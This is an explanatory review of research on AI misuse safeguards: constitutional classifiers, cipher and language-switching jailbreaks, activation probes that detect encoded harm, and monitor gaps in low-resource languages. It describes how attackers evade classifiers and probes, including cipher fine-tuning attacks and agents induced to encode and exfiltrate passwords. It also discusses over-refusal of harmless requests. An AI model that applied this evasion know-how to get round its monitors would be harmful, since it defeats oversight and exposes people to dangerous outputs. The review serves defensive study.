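Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack each system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got the system to answer more than five of eight harmful questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The costs below are relative to the rebuilt system with separate classifiers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
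|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Activation probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cost fell greatly without an obvious loss of robustness. The differences in robustness are harder to interpret because the counts are small. At the rate for separate classifiers, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average. The exchange classifier had two, but the difference could be luck.

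The evidence is better when all three systems that read the whole exchange are combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate for separate classifiers. But for the last two systems in the table, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards, and the guarded model wasn't the same throughout.

There is little reason to believe the final system is more robust than the pair of exchange classifiers before it. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities, and testing of the final system found one. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, so its main advantage was that it cost less to run.

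Counting bounty hunters' successes may also underestimate what the best attackers can do. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the pair of exchange classifiers, the third system in the table, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. For the final system, they report that nobody in the programme found an attack that got all eight questions answered in half the detail of an unguarded model.

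### What disguise costs the attacker

A disguised request that gets past a monitor can still get a worse answer. The model has to decode the request, solve the problem and perhaps encode its reply, and it may make mistakes at any stage. If those mistakes are frequent enough, an attacker gains little from evading the monitor.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with four answer options each, so guessing would score about 25%. Claude Opus 4, a larger and more capable model than Haiku, answered 74.2% correctly in plain text. Under two attacks that disguised both the request and the reply, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

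The difference between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues. If one disguise does much less damage than another, attackers can probably find another that does even less.

Later evidence supports that concern. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five Claude models. They used five sets of harmless biology and science questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%.

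The figure is low partly because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. But this scoring method doesn't easily explain the improvement across models. Losses from ciphers shrank gradually as the models became more capable, and in a check of transcripts from three models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

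Jailbreaks still make models worse at harder tasks, which offers some protection. Performance tended to fall more on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced it by 40% on average. All five models came from one company, and the main tests used multiple-choice questions, which don't require the model to write long, accurate instructions in code. Even so, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on this loss of ability as a safeguard, which is hard to dispute given their figures for Opus 4.6.

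They also ran the jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier, using 25 harmful biology requests and the three models in the study that the classifier protects. Most of the jailbreaks, including most of the ciphers, almost never evaded it. A few elaborate ciphers evaded it more than half the time, but reduced the model's ability by roughly a third. The most effective attack was automated and used no cipher. It evaded the classifier for 92% to 100% of requests and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%.

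This result is fairly encouraging for ciphers, because those that evaded the classifier also damaged the answers most. That may change if future models decode these ciphers as easily as today's models decode base64. The automated attack also shows that a rule about codes can't be expected to catch an attacker who never proposes one.

### Later versions

Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to more subjects and changed what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards on Fable 5, a model launched in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure isn't comparable with the earlier system's 0.05% of queries, because a session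 can contain many queries and the new classifiers deliberately covered most biology and chemistry.

Switching to another model differs from escalation, which sends the case to a stronger check. A user with a harmless request still loses something from the switch, but much less than from a refusal. For example, a teacher who wanted a letter-shift quiz would probably get a good one from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company accepts so many false positives. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. The rule about codes similarly blocks many harmless codes to catch the few that hide something dangerous. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained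 a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more ordinary programming work.

Developers can shrink the margin again once they describe harmless uses in more detail. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

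The three Fable 5 announcements show how Anthropic now handles uncertain flags, but none of them mentions ciphers or coded communication, so it is unclear from them whether the 2025 rule is still in use.

### How much does the rule about codes contribute?

Neither of the two Constitutional Classifiers papers answers this, because neither team trained the same classifier with and without the rule. Sharma and colleagues tested the effects of classifier size, amount of training data, number of rewriting methods, starting model and list of harmless topics. Cunningham and colleagues compared whole systems and different probe designs.

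On a sample of prompts from the prototype's bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with its safety training alone. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the request classifier, which included the rule. But that classifier also screened for every other kind of harmful request, and this may account for nearly all of the improvement.

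The rule's wording isn't enough by itself; a classifier also seems to need examples to apply it well. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same written instructions, including the rule about codes, without special training. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks and added fewer refusals, even though they were based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Blocking the request for a code might matter most when the classifier can't read the cipher. The second check in Cunningham and colleagues' final system came from Haiku 4.5, and Opus 4.5 can decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 can't. The classifier might still detect that the user is explaining a code, even if it can't read the encoded messages. However, the ciphers that the deployed classifier caught in Zhu and colleagues' tests may have been ones it could read, and the results would look the same whether it flagged their content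 or their format.

The false positives are just as hard to attribute. The 26% on difficult chemistry questions almost certainly has nothing to do with codes, because the questions are ordinary exam questions in plain text. The figures for everyday traffic could hide a severe problem for a small group. Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 10,000 is a harmless request to use a private code. A system that refused every one would have a false-positive rate of 100% on those requests, but this would add only 0.01 percentage points to its overall refusal rate, and a total of 0.05% would still look excellent.

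The published list of harmless topics has no entry for puzzles, invented languages or codes. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding topics that a previous classifier had wrongly blocked, so spy games and fantasy languages would be natural candidates. But an attacker can also claim to be playing a spy game. If the classifier allows a code for that reason, it then has to interpret the coded messages that follow, and the rule existed because the reply classifier couldn't do that.

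A direct test would be fairly simple. A developer could train two exchange classifiers on the same data, one with the rule and one without, and set their thresholds so that both refuse the same share of ordinary traffic. It could then compare them on three sets of harmful requests: those with private codes, those with public encodings and those in plain text. A matching set of harmless requests would be just as important, with enough from teachers, novelists and puzzle-setters to measure how often each classifier refuses them.

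## Can a monitor detect encoded harm from a model's internal activity?

A monitor that reads text has to decode a message or detect the agreement that defines the code. An activation probe might not need to do either, because a model that can answer a coded request must represent the request's meaning somewhere in its activations.

A probe that monitors the model's internal activity would remove the gap between what the model can read and what its monitor can read. When the model can't read a cipher, the probe has nothing useful to detect, but the model can't give a useful answer either.

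A probe can misidentify harm because a model's activations also reflect the text's language, topic and phrasing, and whether it is in cipher. The probe learns whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones in its training data. If every ciphered example in that data is harmful, the probe can succeed by detecting the cipher rather than the harm.

### How a probe produces a score

Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations contain, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* recounts, and only later to monitor for harm. The simplest probe uses this formula:

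p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

- h₁ to hₙ are the activations at one point in the model, and n is how many there are, usually several thousand.
- w₁ to wₙ are the weights, one for each activation. Training sets them. A positive weight means that a higher activation counts as evidence of harm, and a negative weight means the opposite.
- b is the bias, a constant that training also sets. It determines the score when the activations give no evidence either way.
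- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1.
- p is the resulting score, which developers read as the probability of harm.

Suppose the quiz host's probe reads three activations, 0.5, 2.0 and −1.0, with weights of 0.4, 1.5 and 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.2 + 3.0 − 0.2 = 3.0. Adding a bias of −1.0 gives 2.0, which the sigmoid converts to 0.88. If the host sets the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags this message.

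A developer also has to decide where in the model to take the activations. A model processes text in a series of layers, and for every token, each layer computes new activations from those of the layer before. Some probes use only the last token of a request, while others average over all the tokens or score each one as it arrives. The developer must also choose how much text each training label covers. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, probes located harm more accurately when the labels applied to short chunks of an agent's work than when one label covered the whole record. The finished probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless records.

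Many studies of probes report AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

### Testing on new languages and ciphers

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, started by looking for the layer where a model represents meaning in much the same way whatever the language. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the same sentences in English, 52 other languages and 20 ciphers. For each layer they then calculated a "U-Score":

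U-Score = (average similarity between a sentence and its own translation) − (average similarity between a sentence and the translations of other sentences)

The U-Score is based on the similarity between lists of activations. If translations have an average similarity of 0.8 and unrelated sentences 0.3, the U-Score is 0.5. If the model can't read a cipher, the activations for a sentence should be no more similar to those for its ciphered version than to those for other ciphered sentences, so the U-Score should be close to zero. The score for natural languages was highest at layer 57 of 81. The score for ciphers was much lower, which suggests the model often failed to recognise what the ciphered sentences meant.

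Verma and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the activations from layer 57. It was slightly more complex than the formula above, with two intermediate steps between the activations and the score. Its training data was 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful, translated into 28 other languages and 8 ciphers. They held out another 24 languages and 12 ciphers for testing.

| Monitor | Widely used languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
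|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| AegisGuard (stricter version) | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |

These figures measure accuracy across seven collections of prompts. The other three monitors read the text itself, and two of them did very badly on ciphers. AegisGuard did better than OMNIGUARD, which is surprising if a monitor has to understand a cipher to judge it.

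The mix of prompts probably explains this. Five of the seven collections contain only harmful prompts, and the other two are about half harmless. A monitor that flagged nothing would score about 14%, and one that flagged everything about 86%. AegisGuard's 83% on ciphers could therefore mean it flags almost anything it can't read. OMNIGUARD's 73% is also below the score for flagging everything, so it doesn't show that the classifier can tell harmful ciphered prompts from harmless ones. On the two mixed collections, OMNIGUARD scored 75% and 77%, well above the roughly 50% for flagging everything, but those figures combine ciphers with natural languages.

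Most of the held-out ciphers were also similar to ones the classifier had trained on, since eight of the twelve were letter shifts and its training included six other letter shifts. Accuracy was 81.9% on the held-out languages and ciphers combined, and 84.9% when the familiar ones were included.

Verma and colleagues also measured how well Llama distinguished positive from negative sentiment in each language, as a rough test of comprehension. The classifier generally did better in languages where Llama did better, as expected. But it sometimes detected harmful prompts fairly accurately in languages or ciphers where Llama's accuracy on sentiment was close to chance. Unless harm is much easier to recognise than sentiment, the classifier was probably using some cue other than Llama's comprehension of the prompt.

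One OMNIGUARD result fits the reasoning very well. Its image version caught nearly all harmful prompts when the text in the image was rotated, mirrored or had words replaced, but only 0.4% when the text was in base64. The model it guarded had only 7 billion parameters and very likely couldn't read base64 from an image.

### Ciphers on customised models

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. An attacker can use this to train a model that refuses harmful requests in plain English but answers them in cipher. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark for comparing ways to detect such attacks. Youstra and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B because smaller models reasoned poorly in cipher.

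They compared four monitors. The first was OpenAI's moderation tool, a small classifier for harmful text. The second was a Claude model from October 2024, prompted to look for harmful content, including encoded messages. The third was the customised model itself, with a similar prompt. The fourth was a probe that applied the formula above to the last token's activations at layer 32. They trained the probe on examples from several customised models so that it wouldn't depend on the peculiarities of any one.

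The table gives the share of harmful ciphered requests that each monitor caught. The probe's training data didn't include the last three rows.

| Kind of cipher | Moderation tool | Prompted Claude | Customised model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number code | 0% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Letter substitution, two keys | 0% | 100% | 99.7–99.8% | 100% |
| Hidden in ordinary verse | 0% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
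| Letter substitution, new key | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Hidden in verse, new variant | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Grid cipher, new family | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The moderation tool was almost useless. Claude caught everything that looked like a cipher, but missed more than half of the messages in one of the two formats that read as ordinary verse. One would expect this pattern from a flag based on format. The prompt told Claude to reject encrypted messages and to choose "unsafe" if in any doubt, so it could flag a strange string without working out what it meant, and its perfect scores are weak evidence that it could read the ciphers. A current model would probably do better on the verse.

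The probe's results are much harder to dismiss, because messages hidden in verse have no odd characters to detect, and the probe still caught 99.3% of them in a variant it had never seen. On models customised for legitimate purposes, such as answering questions about proteins, it was right at least 99.6% of the time on ordinary requests and plain-text harmful requests. A company could therefore use one probe for many customers' models.

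### Why one cipher in training helped so much

Youstra and colleagues trained a probe only on plain text, and it did poorly on ciphers. When they added a single family of ciphers to the training data, its accuracy on the other families rose sharply, and adding more families brought smaller gains. They conclude that the probe had learned a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the cipher.

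Adding ciphered examples to a probe's training data could plausibly help it detect encoded harm. In plain English, harmful requests differ from harmless ones in vocabulary and phrasing as well as meaning, so a probe trained only on English can rely on all three. A cipher removes most of these cues. Training on ciphered examples too makes the probe rely more on whatever the plain and ciphered versions have in common, which may be the meaning.

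However, every ciphered request in CIFR was harmful, in both training and testing, because Youstra and colleagues deliberately did not define harmless use of the attackers' models. A probe could therefore learn to treat the cipher itself as proof of harm.

A simplified version of the quiz host's probe shows why the results are inconclusive. Suppose one activation is 1 when a message asks for an answer, another is 1 when the message is in cipher, and each is otherwise 0. Probe A gives these activations weights of 4 and 0, so it ignores the cipher, while Probe B gives both a weight of 4. Both probes have a bias of −2.

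| Message | Asks for an answer | In cipher | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmless | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Plain, cheating | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ciphered, cheating | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Ciphered, harmless | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both probes classify the first three rows correctly, and CIFR included only equivalents of those three rows. Training would favour Probe B because it is more confident about the ciphered cheating. Only the last row shows the difference, because Probe B would flag the teacher's letter-shift quiz and the proverb in base64.

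Probe B would also improve sharply after training on one family of ciphers if the model represents different ciphers in similar ways, so the jump in accuracy fits either explanation. The real probe may well be a mixture of the two.

Youstra and colleagues also found that the information was spread widely through the activations. They trained a probe, removed the part of the activations it had used, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this 500 times. The first 100 probes were nearly perfect, and the results stayed above chance until about the 300th. This could help a defender, since an attacker who hides one trace of harm may leave many others. But information about the presence of a cipher would probably be spread just as widely, so the finding doesn't help distinguish the two explanations.

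The worry has precedent, since Zhang, Feng and colleagues' probe also seemed to detect harm in a cipher that the underlying model couldn't decode.

### A probe without extra training on ciphers

A better test keeps the text and the probe the same and changes only whether the model can read the cipher. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a probe for Llama 3.1 8B and tests it this way on five ciphers that substitute, rearrange or number individual characters, without retraining it on any of them.

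With the ordinary model, which couldn't read the ciphers, the monitor's AUROC was about 0.60, not much better than guessing. It rose to as much as 0.9885 with versions of the model that had learned the ciphers. In plain text it was 0.999.

A probe that reacted only to strange-looking text should have done about equally well both times, because the text hadn't changed. The difference in its performance is the best evidence so far that a model's understanding of a cipher appears in its activations in a form a probe can use. The evidence isn't conclusive, because learning a cipher could also alter the activations in other ways. The test also covered only visible ciphers, not messages hidden in ordinary prose.

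Unlike the probe in CIFR, this one needed no extra examples of ciphers. One possible reason is that He and colleagues' biology training data already included attacks that disguised requests or replies. Another is that their probe used activations from every layer and many tokens, while CIFR's used one layer and one token.

A high AUROC is also compatible with many false alarms. In plain-text biology tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the probe from He and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.98, but it scored 0.82 when the measure covered only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range where a real monitor would have to operate.

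### Harm, topic and phrasing

Even when prompts are in plain English, probes often detect something other than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on standard collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same collections, but never higher than 43.4% on harmful prompts from other collections, and sometimes close to zero.

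To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts to keep the grammar but make the content innocent, such as a question about making bread. The probes still classified most of these as harmful, with an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. When the researchers rephrased the same innocent content, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned how people phrase the prompts in those collections. A simple word-counting program did nearly as well as the probes on the original test, without using any activations.

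He and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by changing how the probe combines its scores. Earlier probes could flag a conversation because of a few alarming words. Theirs averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens and, during training, combines the eight highest averages, so one suspicious word counts for less. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught about 36% more harmful cases than a strong earlier design. It still did worse on long professional conversations full of technical vocabulary.

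Probes have more trouble separating harmful requests from harmless ones when both are on the same topic. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that share a topic and a similar form but ask for different things. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. The main probes, one for each of five open models, had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad set of harmful and harmless requests, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the pairs. At their original thresholds, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

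Schwarz also found that probes for the three models tested could make the distinction when the training data included matched pairs. The activations already contained the information, but the original training did not require the probes to use it. The same could easily be true of ciphers, and harmless ciphered requests would be the obvious examples to add.

### Detecting the act of encoding

A probe can also be designed to look for encoding. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) concerns AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. A document that an agent reads may contain hidden instructions to encode a password and send it to an attacker. The probe in *MIRAGE* looks for signs that the model is encoding something while it writes.

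Revankar and colleagues trained the monitor on eight of nine kinds of encoding and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each kind. The kinds ranged from letter shifts to acrostics and messages carried by the choice of synonyms. Average AUROC was between 0.975 and 1 for the eight open models they tested. The weakest single result was 0.762, for messages hidden in a paraphrased story on Mistral 7B. The monitor also worked better on activations recorded while the model was writing than on those recorded while it read the finished text back, with an AUROC of 0.997 compared with 0.903 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

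Encoding is difficult for a model, so the probe might have been responding to the difficulty of the task. To check, Revankar and colleagues ran it on 300 school maths problems that the model solved step by step. The average score was 0.0001, compared with 0.9997 for encoded data theft, and no problem reached the flagging threshold of 0.307. This rules out arithmetic reasoning as the explanation, but not difficulty in general, because programming and formal proofs remain untested.

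The probe responded to harmless encoding. In a small comparison with five cases of each kind, average scores were 0.76 for writing under a constraint, such as an acrostic poem, 0.72 for explaining an encoding, and 0.81 for malicious encoding. All three averages are close together and far above the threshold. A developer can use a probe like this to detect that a model is encoding something, but needs other evidence to judge whether that is a problem.

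In the study, the monitor raised no false alerts in 1,489 responses to prompts from outside collections, so the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.25% for similar traffic. But those prompts had nothing to do with encoding, and Revankar and colleagues say the result puts no tight limit on errors for traffic that resembles encoding. For that they used a separate set of 46 harmless tasks, such as explaining base64 or writing an acrostic.

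| Model | Harmless encoding tasks flagged |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 100% |

The same method gave very different results on different models. On Phi-3.5, the probe perfectly separated encoding from ordinary writing but also flagged every harmless encoding task, because the model's activations were similar whatever the encoding was for. A false-positive rate measured on one model may not hold for another.

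The 0% rate for Qwen is also uncertain, because it comes from only 46 tasks and the true rate could be as high as about 8%. It is hard to reconcile with the small comparison, where similar tasks scored far above the same threshold. Mistral's rate fell below 5% after Revankar and colleagues reset the threshold using 200 harmless explanations of encodings, which again suggests that these probes need harmless examples more than anything else.

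MIRAGE also reveals an exception to the reasoning behind probes, because an agent can have a separate program do the encoding instead of the model. Revankar and colleagues tested a Qwen agent on 81 attacks and 45 harmless tasks. The agent refused 27 of the attacks. Of the other 54, the probe caught 31 and missed 23, and many of the misses involved a separate program. A second reading, taken just before the model began its reply, detected signs that the agent was about to delegate the work. Together, the two readings covered 69 of the 81 attacks. Delegated decoding could cause the same problem, although the model would normally still have to read the decoded request before answering it.

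### Attackers who know about the probe

These detection rates would matter less if an attacker could learn to avoid the probe. Neither Youstra and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested attackers who adapt. This omission is especially serious for customised models, because the attacker supplies some of the training data and might be able to influence the activations that the probe relies on. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which models learned to evade activation monitors.

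Revankar and colleagues tested adaptive attacks. In 120 attempts to get an encoded password past the probe with reworded instructions, none succeeded at the normal threshold. But the model encoded the password correctly in only 6 of the 120, so only those six tested the probe, and it caught them all. At a higher threshold, meant to reduce false alarms on harmless encoding, three of the six got through. In all three, the encoding happened to leave the password unchanged, so there was no encoding for the probe to detect.

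More technical attacks suppressed the probe's signal, but the encoded message then came out wrong. Revankar and colleagues suggest that a model can't encode correctly without producing the signal, though they describe this only as a pattern in the attacks they tried. They didn't test attackers who retrain the model to suppress the signal, and customers of a fine-tuning service have that kind of access.

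## Are low-resource languages the same kind of signal?

People usually choose a cipher for a reason, even if it's only a spy game or a quiz sheet, but they seldom choose a language that way. If someone asks for a soup recipe in Swahili, their choice of language probably reveals something about where they live but almost nothing about their intent.

People can still use a language to disguise a harmful request. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Translation software is free, so an evader doesn't need to know the language.

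### Arguments for and against suspicion

The argument for suspicion is that monitors miss more in these languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared monitors' verdicts with human labels on replies to 50 harmful prompts per language. One monitor, Qwen Guard, matched the human labels every time in Korean, but only 86% of the time in Bengali and Telugu and 70% in Swahili.

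Small samples exaggerate such gaps. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a monitor had the same 10% error rate in five languages and was tested on 50 cases per language, its best and worst results would still differ by an average of 9.7 percentage points. The 30-point gap between Korean and Swahili is much too large for small samples to explain.

Their own test used hateful statements without slurs or insults, and harmless messages that resemble hate, such as a quotation that the writer condemns. The larger of two Qwen3Guard monitors missed 8.6% of the hateful statements in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters. Qwen3Guard's developers built it to check requests to language models, so hate speech isn't its normal task, but the differences between languages are large. As with a cipher, if a monitor can barely read a message, its failure to flag the message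 is little evidence that the message is harmless.

The argument against treating low-resource languages as the same kind of signal is that a format-based flag on Swahili would apply to everyone who writes in it, whatever they ask. The teacher with a letter-shift quiz can send it in plain text instead, but someone who speaks only Swahili would set off the flag with every message. An evader could switch to a language the rule doesn't cover.

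Models already wrongly refuse speakers of some of these languages more often. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that one model, Mistral 7B, refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. But the pattern isn't universal. In *TukaBench* (2026), models often refused nearly half of the harmless prompts overall, and English and African languages differed more clearly in how often the answers were off target.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongful flags and missed harm have the same cause. A monitor that recognises harm by familiar words will flag ordinary speech that contains those words and miss harmful speech that doesn't. Making it more sensitive in a language it handles poorly will catch some more harm but also silence more of that language's speakers. Most of the evidence on wrongful flags comes from different populations than the evidence on missed harm, so the claim that both problems affect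 the same people is partly an inference. In the test of five systems, one did worst on both wrongful flags and missed harm in the same language.

Looking only at wrongful flags can also make the worst-served group seem the best treated. A keyword list in the study contained Hindi words only in their native script, so it flagged none of the harmless messages in romanised Hindi but also missed all the hateful ones.

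A developer can use language to route requests without treating it as evidence against the user. If tests show that a cheap monitor reads Swahili badly, the developer can escalate all Swahili requests to one that reads it well. A sudden switch of language might be slightly better evidence of evasion, for example when someone who has written fluent English for an hour sends one request in Zulu. But many multilingual people switch languages mid-sentence, so even that is a poor reason to refuse.

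### Which languages have the weakest safeguards?

A rule against low-resource languages assumes that safeguards are weakest there. The usual measure, the share of harmful requests that succeed, can't show why a safeguard failed. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated the possible causes with a method from educational testing, where researchers estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the models are the pupils, and a safe reply is a correct answer:

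P(safe reply) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's general ability to reply safely.
- δ adjusts that ability for one language, and is negative if the model is less safe there than in English.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all models and prompts.
- τ is any extra difficulty that one prompt has in one language.
- α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
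- σ is the sigmoid function, as in the formula for a probe.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5 and a prompt has a difficulty of 0.5, with α at 1. The chance of a safe reply is σ(1), or 73%. If it falls to 50% in Swahili, the input to σ has dropped from 1 to 0. This could be because this model is weaker in Swahili (δ = −1), because Swahili is harder for every model (γ = 1), or because this particular prompt is harder in Swahili (τ = 1). Telling these apart takes many results. A problem with the prompt should recur across models, for instance, while a problem with the model should recur across prompts.

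Zhang, Patel and colleagues collected 1.9 million replies to 315 prompts in ten languages. The replies came from 61 configurations of commercial models, each a model with a particular randomness setting. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave harmful replies most often in English, and 16 of those were Grok configurations. Across all its configurations, Grok gave harmful replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Most models are counted several times, so the 22 configurations represent far fewer models. On a second set of prompts, 22 configurations again gave harmful replies most often in English.

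Confusion could have produced this result, as it did with base64 in Maddula's study. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that only 40.0% of 200 non-harmful replies in Chinese and Hindi from small models were real refusals, while 51.5% were failures to answer properly in the language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked Grok for this problem and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of replies, far too few to explain the difference.

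Low-resource languages had more prompts that were unexpectedly hard. After adjusting for the general difficulty of each language, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. These prompts were often about physical matters such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few serious errors mattered, such as translating "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found that in 12, the idea was foreign to the culture or the request came across differently.

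The study measured the models' own refusals, and a separate monitor may be weak in different languages than the models are. But Grok was safest in Bengali, so a developer who gave its Bengali requests extra scrutiny on the assumption that its safeguards were weaker there would be mistaken.

### Changing only the language of the request

Some developers have a monitor check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent takes it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested whether the monitor's verdict depends on the language of the user's request. They used 1,220 recorded steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, from tasks with 58 different instructions. They translated only the instructions, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The proposed action, the agent's earlier work and the correct verdict stayed the same.

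Some monitors change their verdicts for trivial reasons, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger also measured how often a small change in spacing altered each monitor's verdict, and subtracted that rate from the rate for translation. Among nine monitors with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the difference averaged 1.5 percentage points for French, 3.1 for Turkish and 4.4 for Amharic. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it.

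The type of error tended to depend on the monitor's size. Open monitors with 12 billion to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more safe steps. The largest increase was 5.0 points, or about 43 of the 868 safe steps, for Nemotron 3.5 in Amharic. Only monitors with fewer than 10 billion parameters had a statistically significant drop in detection. Nemotron Nano 9B caught only 54% of unsafe steps when requests were in English, and 7.4 points fewer when they were in Amharic.

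The extra blocking amounts to a format-based flag that nobody designed. A later analysis of the same data supports this reading. In most of the monitors that overblocked, verdicts changed more often when the request was not restated elsewhere in the record, as though the foreign language itself had counted against the user. The changes were concentrated in a few instructions. One monitor, TS-Guard, blocked 12% of the steps for a request to recommend a hotel in Paris, but 92% when the request was in Turkish. With only 58 instructions, a few cases like this can strongly affect the averages.

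Demirkiran and Ernstberger found no significant change for Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash in any language they tested, although they didn't test Claude in Swahili or Amharic. Gemini's verdicts were also identical when it didn't receive the request at all, so the rest of the record was enough for it to judge the action. Its stability therefore doesn't show how well it reads Amharic.

### When everyday spelling looks like disguise

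Even a widely spoken language can be unfamiliar to a monitor when people write it informally. Bangla has roughly 250 million speakers and its own script, but people often type it in Latin letters or mix it with English, Hindi or Urdu. For example, "Bikretar kache kibhabe sohayota chaibo?" means "How should I ask the seller for help?" This may be as unfamiliar as a cipher to a monitor trained only on Bangla script, although many Bangla speakers write this way every day.

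Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, tested 698 safe and 1,351 unsafe prompts, each in Bangla script, in romanised Bangla and in a mixture of languages. Six general language models, when asked to classify the prompts, labelled 47.0% of the unsafe ones as safe in Bangla script, 49.1% in mixed text and 63.4% in romanised text. Three specialised monitors had these error rates:

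| Monitor | Harm missed, Bangla script | Harm missed, romanised | Safe prompts flagged, Bangla script | Safe prompts flagged, romanised |
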